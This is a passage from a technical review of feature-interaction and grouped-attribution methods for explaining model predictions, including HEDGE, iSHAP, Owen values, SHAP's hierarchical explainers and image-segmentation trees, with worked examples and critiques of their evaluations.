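HEDGE cuts off "film" first. "Film" is then a neighbour for the next cut, but it interacts with nothing, so the other two scores remain 11 and 9. HEDGE chooses the cut with the lower score, which separates "not very" from "bad". The last cut separates "not" from "very", whose interaction is 1.5.

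| Cut | Interaction | Spans after the cut, with importance scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | "not very bad film" 4 | 4 |
| Before "film" | 0 | "not very bad" 3, "film" 1 | 4 |
| Before "bad" | 9 | "not very" 0, "bad" −6, "film" 1 | −5 |
| Before "very" | 1.5 | "not" 0, "very" 0, "bad" −6, "film" 1 | −5 |

In the table, "bad" alone scores −6 and "not very" alone scores 0, but together they score 3, so combining them changes the verdict from negative to positive. The last cut, between "not" and "very", leaves the sum unchanged even though their interaction is 1.5, because the two words interact only when "bad" is present and the importance scores are computed without it.

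The result is the same tree that SII produces by merging neighbours, and it splits "very bad", the pair that a grammarian would keep together. A cut before "bad" separates three joint effects, 8, −2 and 3, which sum to 9, while a cut after "not" separates only two, 8 and 3, which sum to 11. HEDGE makes the cut before "bad", even though it breaks more interactions, because the negative one lowers the sum.

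### Negative interactions

The printed rule minimises the signed interaction score, so HEDGE splits features that have a strong negative interaction before it splits features that don't interact. Ju and colleagues objected that, without an absolute value, the method ignores interactions in which two groups of words reduce each other's attributions.

Whether this is a problem depends on the predicted class. If the text were only "very bad film", the model would predict the negative class, and the interaction between "very" and "bad" would change from −2 to +2 because it supports that prediction. HEDGE would then correctly split off "film" first.

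HEDGE can separate words that duplicate each other before it separates words that don't interact at all. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to an empty review or to "film" alone, and 1 to any text that contains "superb" or "brilliant". In "superb brilliant film", the interaction across a cut after "superb" is $1-1-1+0.5=-0.5$, and across a cut before "film" it is $1-1-0.5+0.5=0$. HEDGE therefore separates "superb" from "brilliant" first and keeps "brilliant film" together, although "film" interacts with neither word. Cases like this are probably common in long reviews, because a probability can't rise above 1 however many words support it. An early cut may mean that two spans are independent, or that either one would have been enough for the prediction.

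### Deleting the top words

The main automatic test of HEDGE was the same kind of word-deletion test that Ju and colleagues used for HE. Its formal name is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For the top $k$ per cent of words in each of $N$ texts, the score is

$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[p(\hat y_i\mid x_i)-p\bigl(\hat y_i\mid\tilde x_i^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is text $i$ without those words. With BERT on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, HEDGE scored 0.411, compared with 0.355 for Shapley values estimated by sampling.

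This result gives no evidence about the tree. The ranking uses the importance scores of the single words at the bottom level, which come from running the model on one word at a time. Those words and scores are the same in every possible tree, so a tree made of random cuts would also have scored 0.411.

The single-word scores can miss important words, too. In the running example, they rank "film" first, at 1, but deleting it only lowers the phrase's score from 4 to 3. The Shapley values rank "not" first, and deleting that word lowers the score to −7. Two things may explain why HEDGE did better on IMDB: long reviews contain many words with a strong sentiment of their own, and a limited sample gives noisy Shapley values for several hundred words. Neither explanation depends on where HEDGE made its cuts.

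Two later papers used HEDGE as a baseline. The figures below are AOPC scores for BERT, and the last four rows are for deleting 20% of the words.

| Texts | Source | HEDGE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Chen, Zheng and Ji | 0.411 | 0.355 (sampled Shapley values) |
| SST-2 film reviews | Ju and colleagues | 0.441 | 0.497 (LIME) |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Ju and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.753 (LIME) |
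| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Chen, Li and colleagues | 0.134 | 0.113 (ASIV) |
| TREC questions | Chen, Li and colleagues | 0.079 | 0.106 (ASIV) |

HEDGE's advantage over simpler scores disappears in three of the four later tests. The absolute values are also hard to compare across papers. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes both consist of short passages from film reviews, yet the same method on the same kind of model scored 0.441 on one and 0.134 on the other.

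The test by Ju and colleagues does take account of the tree. They divided each cluster's score equally among its words and considered both whole clusters and single words for deletion. HEDGE averaged 54.7, slightly above leave-one-out without a tree (52.5) and slightly below LIME without one (56.2 in the 2022 version of the paper).

Even the small gain over leave-one-out is weak evidence for the clusters. Ju and colleagues merged words at random in a related test that measured the model's accuracy. On SST-2, the random tree slightly outperformed the scores without a tree at some deletion rates. They suggested that a random group of words in a short sentence has a fair chance of containing a meaningful combination. Random merging did not help on the longer MNLI inputs.

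### Scattering phrases and asking readers

A second measure, the cohesion score, tests whether scattering the words of the most important span across the text weakens the prediction, as it should if the model relies on those words as a unit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also used this test to compare their interaction trees with HEDGE.

HEDGE had higher cohesion scores than agglomerative contextual decomposition on both SST and IMDB, but the comparison covered only the LSTM. The two methods differ both in how they score a group and in whether they merge or split, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Scattering eight words also disturbs a review more than scattering two, so a method that tends to choose longer spans has an advantage unrelated to interaction.

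The human test used 100 IMDB reviews and nine annotators. Each annotator saw the word or phrase that a method had scored highest and guessed the LSTM's prediction. The coherence score, which is the share of correct guesses, was 0.89 for HEDGE and 0.85 for LIME.

That gap amounts to four reviews in a hundred. LIME scores single words, while HEDGE could show a phrase of up to five words, so its readers often had more text to go on. The definition of $\psi$ also means that HEDGE's top phrase strongly suggests the predicted class when given to the model alone, so it's unsurprising that people who read only that phrase reach the same verdict. The test supports using the importance score to choose a telling phrase, but it doesn't show that the model combined the words in the order shown in the tree.

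### Is it better to split than to merge?

In an appendix, Chen, Zheng and Ji used the phrase "a waste of good performance" to argue for splitting features from the top rather than merging them from the bottom. Merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree, whereas splitting produced the group "waste of good" halfway down, where a reader could see "waste" turn "good" negative. They attributed this to errors at the bottom level, which has the most features and therefore the least accurate interaction scores. When merging, those errors carry over into every later step.

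The reasoning is sound but incomplete. HEDGE computes its first cut exactly, because there are no neighbours to leave out, and needs the approximation only for later cuts, where a mistake affects fewer words. But if the first cut wrongly separates two words, no later step can reunite them. The first cut also depends on the model's output for half a review with padding in place of the other half, an input unlike anything in its training data.

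One phrase is not enough to decide this. A fair comparison would use the same interaction score in both directions on a whole test set and then compare the trees.

Splitting also depends more on the contiguity constraint than merging does. Without it, a merging method that starts with 20 words has only 190 pairs to compare, but a splitting method would have to search about half a million divisions for its first step.

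### One partition instead of a tree

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) introduces iSHAP, which searches for a single division of the features into groups. A reader who wants to know only which features belong together doesn't need a full tree. iSHAP gives each group one score, and the scores add up to the prediction. It works on tables, whose columns have no natural order, so any features may share a group.

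A good partition should meet two conditions. The groups' separate values should add up to nearly the full prediction, and the groups should be small. With the baseline set to $v(\emptyset)=0$, iSHAP chooses the partition $\Pi$ that minimises

$$\Bigl(v(N)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|\,(|S|-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is the squared error from treating the groups as independent. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each pair of features that share a group. Without this penalty, the best partition would always be a single group containing every feature.

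The four words have 15 possible partitions. Four of them are enough to show how the trade-off works.

| Partition | Sum of values | Squared error | Pairs in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" / "very" / "bad" / "film" | −5 | 81 | 0 |
| "not … bad" / "very" / "film" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "not very bad" / "film" | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| "not very bad film" | 4 | 0 | 6 |

If $\lambda$ is below ½, the best partition is "not very bad" and "film", whose values of 3 and 1 add up exactly to the phrase's score of 4. Between ½ and 80, the best partition keeps only "not" and "bad" together, with an error of 1. Above 80, every word is in its own group. These thresholds depend on the units of the output. If every score in the example doubled, the squared errors would quadruple but the count of pairs would stay the same, so the thresholds would become 2 and 320. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one application therefore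 can't be assumed to suit another.

After choosing the partition, iSHAP treats each group as a player and computes the Shapley values of this smaller game. It also reports how much of a group's value comes from interaction, which is the group's value minus the sum of the values its members have alone. For "not very bad", this is 9, the same as its interaction benefit.

The objective checks only the total for the full input, so errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose one pair of features adds 5 when both are present, another pair subtracts 5, and nothing else affects the output. The prediction is 0, and each feature alone is worth 0. The partition into four single features therefore has no error and no penalty, and iSHAP would report no interactions.

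### Ruling out pairs in advance

Ten features have 115,975 partitions, and 20 have about 52 trillion. Xu and colleagues reduce the search with a statistical test for each pair of features:

1. Draw random masks in which each feature is present with probability ½, and run the model on each masked input.
2. For a given pair, sort the outputs into four sets, according to whether both features were present, only the first, only the second, or neither.
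3. Use Welch's t-test, which compares averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether the averages for "both" and "neither" have the same sum as the averages for the two single features.
4. If the difference is significant, draw an edge between the two features in a graph.

Every pair uses the same model runs. The tested quantity is the average discrete derivative over equally weighted contexts, which is the Banzhaf interaction index with its sign reversed. Its absolute value is 9.5 for "not" and "bad" and 0 for any pair that includes "film".

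Features may share a group only if a path of edges connects them. The condition allows paths because separating features that are linked only indirectly can still lose an interaction. In the model $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, the first and third features have no joint effect, but if they are in different groups, $x_2$ can't be grouped with both. If $x_2$ joins $x_1$, the sum of the groups' values loses $x_2x_3$, and if it joins $x_3$, the sum loses $x_1x_2$. Only the group of all three gives the correct total.

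Xu and colleagues prove that two features whose effects are additive never share a group in the best partition, since splitting the group would lower the penalty without adding error. In their test, a significant average interaction proves that two features interact, but an average of zero doesn't prove that they are additive, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel out. They cancel out for every pair in the majority vote among three voters, so the graph has no edges, and iSHAP is left with three single voters worth 0 each, although together they are worth 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may eliminate such pairs, but report that it helped far more than it hurt in their experiments.

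The tests can also produce false edges. The printed algorithm applies its significance level to each pair separately, and the experiments on artificial functions used a level of 0.01. At that level, 100 features that don't interact would produce about 50 false edges on average from 4,950 tests. A false edge allows two features to share a group, but they are merged only if that improves the objective.

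Exact search then examines every partition that the graph allows. The greedy version starts with single features and repeatedly makes the merge that lowers the objective most. It stops when no merge lowers the objective further, whereas the tree builders have no built-in stopping rule. In the running example, with a small $\lambda$, the greedy version first joins "not" and "bad", then adds "very", and stops before adding "film".

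### How well iSHAP recovers groups

Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on random functions of 4 to 100 variables whose true groups were known. Each function was a sum of terms, one for each separate group, and each term was either a product of the group's variables or the sine of their weighted sum. iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than selecting the sets with the highest $n$-Shapley scores. That comparison stops at about 10 variables, where computing the $n$-Shapley values took more than ten minutes per explanation. The greedy search was nearly as accurate as the exact one.

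Adding the statistical test to the search raised the F1 score for recovered groups by 47% in the greedy version and 20% in the exact one, and cut the running time by 53% and 95%, respectively. But all these functions consist of separate groups by design, as iSHAP assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how the method behaves when interactions overlap.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested how well explanations predict a model's output on new inputs. They took two rows from a dataset, built a new row by choosing each feature at random from one or the other, and predicted the output by adding the matching scores from the two explanations. iSHAP had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. On a credit dataset, for example, its $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.9, while SHAP, LIME and $n$-Shapley values reached 0.6 to 0.7.

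The design favours iSHAP, though. Its explanation has no score for part of a group, so Xu and colleagues redrew any new row that took some members of a group from one source and some from the other. iSHAP was therefore never tested on rows that split a group. Larger groups also kept the permitted rows closer to the originals, and with a single group, the only permitted rows would be exact copies.

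One case study explains a prediction for a dry, fairly warm and calm winter Saturday in a bicycle-rental dataset with ten features. Of the 1,024 $n$-Shapley values for that day, 751 were nonzero. iSHAP instead reported two groups of interacting features. The first contained season, humidity and temperature, and the second contained weekday and wind speed.

In a model of survival among hospitalised Covid-19 patients, ordinary Shapley values gave a 55-year-old man's high blood pressure a positive score of 7.1 percentage points, which looks like a mistake. iSHAP grouped age, high blood pressure and diabetes together, with a strong positive interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that the two conditions reduced the predicted chance of survival much less at 55 than among the older patients who made up most of the data. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the Shapley values for this patient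 add up to 39.5 points and the iSHAP scores to 35.9, although both should equal the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Greedy iSHAP took less than a second for this patient, while computing the full set of $n$-Shapley values took 30 minutes. The exact version can explain up to 32 features within an hour, and the greedy version works with hundreds. In a user study for the version published in 2025, people perceived iSHAP as more interpretable and trustworthy. Like the trust ratings for agglomerative contextual decomposition, this result measures perception and not whether the groups are right.

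*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) also gives one attribution to each group, but it puts variables in the same group if the function cannot be written as a sum that separates them. On the running example, this produces the same two groups as iSHAP with a small $\lambda$. The two methods differ when interactions are weak. Under an exact version of the *Shapley Sets* criterion, a joint effect of 0.001 keeps two features in the same group, just as an effect of 8 would, whereas iSHAP ignores the effect if the penalty for grouping the pair is larger than the error from separating it.

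### Tree or partition?

A partition works better than a tree when the model is close to a sum of separate groups and the reader wants a few numbers that add up. "Not very bad" contributes 3 and "film" contributes 1, which fully accounts for the 4. A tree must also group "very" first with either "not" or "bad", and that choice depends on the interaction index rather than on anything a reader would want to know. Partitions also suit tables better, because HEDGE would give different trees for the same data if someone rearranged the columns.

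The two formats overlap, since stopping HEDGE after its first cut gives the partition that iSHAP finds with a small $\lambda$. But with a larger $\lambda$, iSHAP puts "not … bad" in one group and "very" in another, a partition that a tree of contiguous spans cannot produce.

Partitions work badly when interactions overlap in chains. If each word of a sentence interacts with the next, as in $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+\cdots$, the only partition without error puts the whole sentence in one group, which explains nothing. Raising $\lambda$ forces a division, but the explanation then omits the interactions across the boundaries. Xu and colleagues plan to let a feature belong to several groups, which would solve this problem but make the explanation longer. A tree works better than a partition because it still shows which links are weakest and where a phrase changes its sentiment. When a model has misclassified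 a film review, the analyst may be looking for exactly the place where "bad" turns into mild praise, which a partition hides inside a single group with a score of 3.

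## How is a prediction shared out along a given feature hierarchy?

A partition gives "not very bad" a single score of 3 without dividing it among the words. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, divides the credit among features that are already grouped. The groups might come from a method that merges or splits features by their interactions, from correlations in the data, or from the way the data are stored.

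### Groups first, then members

As with the Shapley value, the features arrive in random order and each gets credit for what it adds. The difference is that the members of a group must arrive one after another, with no outsider in between. Suppose there are $m$ groups, and feature $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $g$ members. Let $H$ be a set of other groups and $Q_H$ all the features in them. The Owen value of $i$ is

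$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\bigr].$$

The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in $H$ arrive before $G$. The second is the probability that, within $G$, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Every other group is therefore either completely present or completely absent when $i$ arrives.

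In "not very bad film", suppose the hierarchy groups "very" with "bad" and leaves "not" and "film" on their own. "Film" always adds 1 to the prediction, so only the order of the other three words matters. Two of their six orders split the group by putting "not" between "very" and "bad", so four orders remain.

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "very" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, bad | 0 | 0 | 3 |
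| not, bad, very | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| very, bad, not | 11 | 0 | −8 |
| bad, very, not | 11 | −2 | −6 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **−0.25** | **−2.25** |

With the 1 for "film", the scores add up to 4, as efficiency requires.

The calculation also works in two steps. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) describes this as taking Shapley values of Shapley values. Treated as one player, the group "very bad" has a Shapley value of −2.5. This value becomes −2 if "very" is masked throughout, and 0 if "bad" is masked instead. These numbers define a game between the two words, in which the Shapley values are −0.25 for "very" and −2.25 for "bad".

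The members' scores therefore add up to the group's own Shapley value of −2.5, while the ordinary Shapley values of "very" and "bad" add up to −2.

*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) lists the five axioms that Owen used to characterise the Owen value. Three carry over from the Shapley value: efficiency, additivity and the condition that a feature with no effect scores zero. The other two replace the Shapley value's symmetry axiom, one for features within a group and one for whole groups. Under the axiom for whole groups, two groups that add the same amount to every combination of other groups get the same total, whatever their sizes.

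This axiom is the most debatable of the five when the players are features. In a product of four features, with three of them in one group, the group and the remaining feature each get ½, so each grouped feature gets 1/6. That seems fair if the three columns record the same fact in three ways, but arbitrary if an analyst grouped them for convenience. He and colleagues prove that a weaker axiom about groups can replace this one if another condition is added. But the weaker axiom still requires an equal split in this example, because it applies whenever no member of either group adds anything without every member of the other.

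### Why "very" changes sign

A different grouping of the same four words gives different scores, although the model and the value function stay the same.

| Words grouped together | not | very | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 5 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| "very bad" | 5.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | 1 |
| "not … bad" | 4.75 | 0.5 | −2.25 | 1 |
| "not very" | 4.75 | −0.25 | −1.5 | 1 |
| "not very bad" | 5 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

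"Very" lowers the score by 2 if it is added when "bad" is present and "not" is absent. This can't happen when "not" and "bad" form a group, because "very" must come before both or after both. It then adds either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. If "very" and "bad" form the group instead, "very" can still lower the score by 2, and one of the two orders in which it adds 1 is no longer allowed, so its average is negative.

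Möbius coefficients show which interactions are responsible:

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{m_T\,|G\cap T|},$$

where $m_T$ is the number of groups with a member in $T$. Each interaction is split equally among the groups that take part in it, and each group then splits its share equally among its participating members. A pairwise interaction is always divided in half, whether its two features are in the same group or not. Grouping can therefore change the scores only through interactions of three or more features, and only when the groups contribute unequal numbers of them.

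In the running example, the three-word effect of +3 accounts for every difference in the table. Without groups, each word gets 1 from this effect. With "very" and "bad" grouped, "not" gets 1.5 and the other two get 0.75 each.

The choice of clusters therefore reflects an interpretation of the input. Grouping "not" with "bad" treats "very" as a modifier of a mildly positive phrase, while grouping "very" with "bad" treats it as part of a negative one. Both are defensible, and the Owen value provides no basis for choosing between them. Building the tree from SII scores would give "very" a value of 0.5 if any two words can merge, but −0.25 if only neighbours can. Whether the word counts for or against the film would then depend on the neighbours-only rule, which is adopted to keep the clusters readable.

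### Several levels of groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, and the credit then passes down one level at a time. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a recursive formula for this, having found none in the published literature. For a binary tree, let $\Omega_i(Q,T)$ be the credit of feature $i$ in cluster $T$ when the features in $Q$ are already present. If $T$ splits into $T_1$, which contains $i$, and $T_2$, then

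$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1).$$

The recursion starts at the root with $Q$ empty. When it reaches a cluster that the analyst doesn't want to split further, it divides the cluster's contribution $v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)$ equally among the members.

The tree in this example merges "very" with "bad", then adds "not", then "film". At the root, "film" makes no difference to the other words. At the next split, "not" adds 0 alone and 11 to "very bad", so it gets the average, 5.5. The remaining words also keep the scores they had when "very bad" was the only group.

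Extra levels matter more when an interaction spans them. In a product of four features, a tree that merges $a$ with $b$, then adds $c$, then $d$, gives $d$ a score of ½, $c$ ¼, and $a$ and $b$ ⅛ each. All four features are equally necessary, but $d$ gets four times as much credit as $a$ or $b$. A tree made of two pairs gives each feature ¼, the same as its Shapley value. The shape of a tree can therefore distort the scores even if nobody intended the shape to mean anything.

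### PartitionExplainer and CoalitionExplainer

SHAP, a widely used Python library for Shapley explanations, has two tools for scoring features along a tree. PartitionExplainer uses a binary tree, which it can build by clustering the columns of the data. CoalitionExplainer accepts any nested hierarchy that the user specifies. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* applies both tools to a model of house prices. One of its hierarchies puts the number of rooms, number of bedrooms, occupancy and house age in one branch. The other branch contains two pairs, latitude with longitude and income with population. The library's documentation calls the results Owen values when there is one level of groups and Winter values when the groups are nested.

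The main advantage of a binary tree is that it requires fewer runs of the model. Each split doubles the number of contexts in which the clusters below it must be scored, but a balanced tree has only $\log_2 n$ levels. By the recursion above, a balanced tree over $n$ features requires $\tfrac23(n^2-1)$ masked inputs, plus the empty and the full input. For 16 features, that is 172 runs instead of 65,536. For 1,024 features, the total is still about 700,000, so the tool also accepts a limit on the number of runs and leaves some clusters unsplit.

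The saving depends on how balanced the tree is. If the features join one at a time, as they do in the trees for "not very bad film", the recursion still uses all $2^n$ subsets.

SHAP's demonstration describes the binary-tree scores as a good estimate of Shapley values. A better explanation for this than the one it gives is that all trees divide pairwise interactions in the same way. In a model with no interactions beyond pairs, a balanced tree gives the exact Shapley values in quadratic time. In other models, the error grows only with the interactions among three or more features. The demonstration's explanation is that the tool measures what each feature adds when all the others are masked and when all are present, and that these two amounts bound the feature's score. This fails for "very", which adds 0 alone and 1 to the rest of the phrase but scores −0.25 when grouped with "bad".

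CoalitionExplainer compares each cluster with every combination of its siblings, so a node with $K$ branches needs on the order of $2^K$ runs. In the demonstration, it reproduced the exact Shapley values when all eight features were siblings, and it reproduced PartitionExplainer's values when given the same binary tree. On 99 rows, the flat version took 24.8 seconds, while the library's standard exact method took 10.1. The binary version took 5.0 seconds, and PartitionExplainer took 2.1 with a tree computed beforehand. The notebook also times two custom hierarchies, but its code passes them to PartitionExplainer, so those figures don't measure CoalitionExplainer.

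### Correlated features or interacting ones?

A tree built from the columns of a dataset groups features that vary together, whether or not the model combines them. Aas, Jullum and Løland's *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (2019) used such a tree for a model that predicted mortgage defaults. The model's 28 features were summaries of six series of daily bank data, such as the mean, maximum and minimum balance of an account.

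Kendall's $\tau$ measured the dependence between two features. It is the share of customer pairs that both features rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The distance between features was $1-|\tau|$, so features with a strong negative correlation also counted as close. Agglomerative clustering with complete linkage then reduced the 28 features to 12 groups.

Aas and colleagues computed a Shapley value for each feature and added up the values in each group, instead of using the Owen value. This sum can differ from the group's worth as one player, as it does for "very bad". They did this to make the explanation easier to read. If ten correlated features each have a small score, all ten may be missing from a list of the most important features, even though their total would put the group near the top.

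The choice of masking method still matters when features are grouped. For one customer, Aas and colleagues found that one group of features raised the predicted risk of default more than any other group when they allowed for dependence between features, but lowered it the most when they masked features as if they were independent.

Clustering tabular features by correlation requires no runs of the model and gives the same groups for every prediction, so an analyst can compare customers, or even two models, group by group. With the Owen value, these groups also avoid some impossible inputs, because the method masks a group either entirely or not at all when it computes credit for features outside it. When it divides credit within a group, it can still create an input in which an account's maximum balance is below its minimum.

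Grouping features can correct for duplicated evidence. Suppose a fraud detector gives a score of 1 if any of three warning signs is present, and two of these signs are copies of each other. The Shapley value gives each sign ⅓, so the copied evidence gets ⅔ in total. Grouping the copies gives ½ to the pair and ½ to the independent sign. Naudot and colleagues also use fraud detection to support the Owen value, arguing that correlated features belong to the same channel of evidence. The correction works only when the features interact, so if the model simply added up the three signs, grouping would leave their scores unchanged.

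Clusters built from interactions show which features the model combined for a given input. Building them usually requires many runs of the model, and they can change from one prediction to the next, so they are better suited to diagnosing a single error than to reporting on thousands of customers. Using them to compute the Owen value requires some care, because the interactions then affect the scores twice, through the tree and through the division of credit.

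### Trees that follow the picture

An image has too many pixels for an exact calculation, so PartitionExplainer stops after a set number of model runs and spreads the credit of each unsplit region evenly over its pixels. Its default tree divides the image into smaller and smaller rectangles, halving the longer side each time. Rectangles rarely match the outline of an object, so the method needs many runs to separate, for example, a dog from the grass around it.

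ShapBPT replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree, an older tool for representing an image at several scales. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{colour range}^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities describe the merged region. The colour term keeps unlike regions apart, the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced, and the perimeter term favours compact shapes. Rashid and colleagues assume that pixels of similar colour in a coherent shape will usually have similar Shapley values. The tree doesn't depend on the model at all. The model comes in only afterwards, when the method chooses which regions to split further.

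Seven experiments compared the two kinds of tree on tasks including image classification, object detection and finding defects in photographs of hazelnuts. With the same number of runs, the new trees did better on average at matching the outlines of objects and at identifying regions that changed the model's output. With only 100 runs, they beat most of the other methods. In a test on 100 images, leaving colour out of the merging rule lowered the best overlap with the object by 24%, while leaving out the perimeter lowered it by 4%.

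One experiment used an artificial model whose output was the share of the object's pixels left unmasked. Because this model has no interactions, both trees would give exactly the same scores if fully expanded. ShapBPT's advantage in this experiment came entirely from reaching the object's edge in fewer steps.

ShapBPT's sharp outlines should be interpreted cautiously when the model is a real one. If a classifier recognises a dog by a patch of its fur, ShapBPT may spread the credit evenly over a much larger region of the same colour. The explanation would then match the dog's outline better than the patch the classifier actually used does, and people might prefer it for that reason. In the paper's user study, 20 participants ranked four explanations for each of four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and the rectangular version first in 6%. These rankings measure how helpful the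 pictures looked, so the tests that masked regions and checked the model's output are better evidence that the scores are right.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) builds its tree partly from the model's scores. It divides the image along detected edges, runs the model on each region alone, and merges neighbours with similar scores. This is meant to satisfy the positive $\mathcal T$-property, which requires that if the model recognises a category in a region, it also recognises that category in every larger region of the tree containing the first. A grid can violate this condition if it joins a dog's face to a large area of distracting background.

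Zhou and colleagues claim to prove that their merging rule guarantees the property, but the proof ignores interactions because it assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. If two neighbouring regions each score 1 alone and 0 together, the rule merges them immediately because their scores are equal, but the merged region does not belong to the category.

Their restatement of Owen's axioms has a similar problem. It requires two features in a group to get equal scores if they add the same amount within that group. "Not" and "very" both add 0 when no other words are present, yet when they are grouped together, their Owen values are 4.75 and −0.25. Owen's original symmetry axiom requires equal scores only if the two features add the same amount in every context, including when features from other groups are present.

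The experimental results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues used photographs with known object outlines to compare O-Shap with several methods, including standard SHAP and h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Agreement with its bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

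O-Shap matched the outlines best, but both other methods did better on bounding boxes. Comparing the new segmentation with rectangles and standard colour-based regions would isolate its value, but the paper does this only with example heatmaps, not a table of scores. The claim that O-Shap scales better is also doubtful. When the images grew from 32 to 256 pixels a side, O-Shap's time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, while SHAP's rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds.

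### Groups that come with the data

Some data are already grouped and need no clustering. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAPformer, a model that forecasts electricity demand from a week of past demand and other inputs such as temperature and holidays. Each past day's demand is one player, as is each of the other inputs, which leaves few enough players to evaluate every subset. On real data from a German grid operator, an explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for SHAP's standard sampling method on a similar model. Grouping accounts for only part of this gain, because the model can also ignore absent inputs directly instead of replacing them with sampled values.

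Sussek and Heindorf applied the Owen value to temporal graph networks, which make predictions from a sequence of timed events between nodes, such as users editing Wikipedia pages. Each event is a group whose members are the event's features, its time, and the information that the node at the other end passes on from its own neighbours. The members' Owen values add up to the event's score, so a reader can find an important event and then see how much each member contributed to its score.

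The two-step definition also gives a way to estimate each feature's contribution. The method samples $k$ sets of other events and $l$ sets of the chosen event's features, and runs the model on every combination. Averaging over the sets of events estimates the event's contribution with each set of features, and a standard Shapley estimator then divides that contribution among the features. This takes about $k\cdot l$ runs, whereas the number needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with both the number of events and the number of features. Scoring whole events took 1.8 seconds, but estimating feature contributions still took about 50 seconds per event, so Sussek and Heindorf analysed only the top three events for each prediction.

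The tests kept only the highest-scoring parts of the input and measured how well the model reproduced its original output. Across four datasets and several measures, the feature-level method had an average rank of 1.58 and the event-level method 2.19, ahead of two earlier explainers at 2.92 and 3.31. The feature-level method had an advantage over methods that had to keep whole events because it could keep the useful part of an event and discard the rest. The tests didn't include ungrouped Shapley values for the features, so they can't show whether the Owen value's grouping improved the ranking.

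A more persuasive example is a fault that the method helped to uncover. Sussek and Heindorf trained a network to predict the absolute time of an event from data that should have revealed only time differences, which were all equal. This should have been impossible, but the network did it well. One event consistently had a high score, and the Owen values assigned most of that score to the node at the other end, although that node's features were all zero and it had no earlier events to pass on.

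The network filled the missing places in a node's history with dummy events at time 0. It normally gave these almost no attention. When a node had no real history, however, all the attention went to the dummy events, and the gap between time 0 and the present revealed the answer. The Owen values narrowed the search from a whole event to one node's missing history, but it took reading the code to identify the dummy events as the cause.

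## How can one tell whether the interactions and clusters reflect the model?

Sussek and Heindorf could confirm what their Owen values suggested because the network's code contained the dummy events. Reading the code rarely helps with a language model, since what it has learned is spread over millions of weights. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence, for example by checking whether interactions match known structure in the data, such as grammar or the outline of an object.

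### Agreement with known structure

The broadest study of this kind exists in two versions. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured pairwise interactions in language, speech and image models. The revised version, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), dropped the image experiments and reversed one of the main findings.

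The language models were GPT-2, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it, and BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. Singhvi and colleagues measured the joint effect of each pair of tokens on the prediction of another token. In both models, the interaction was weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when the pair was farther from the predicted token. To keep these effects out of their other comparisons, they compared only pairs that matched on both distances.

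Singhvi and colleagues measured closeness in grammar by counting the links between two tokens in a dependency parse, a diagram that connects each word to the word it modifies. If a model uses grammar, tokens fewer links apart should interact more, so the correlation between distance and interaction should be negative. In the 2025 version, GPT-2 had 15 significant correlations, one for each combination of distances, and all were negative, between −0.05 and −0.09. BERT had ten, half of them positive. Even a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, though Singhvi and colleagues call the GPT-2 result a strong correlation.

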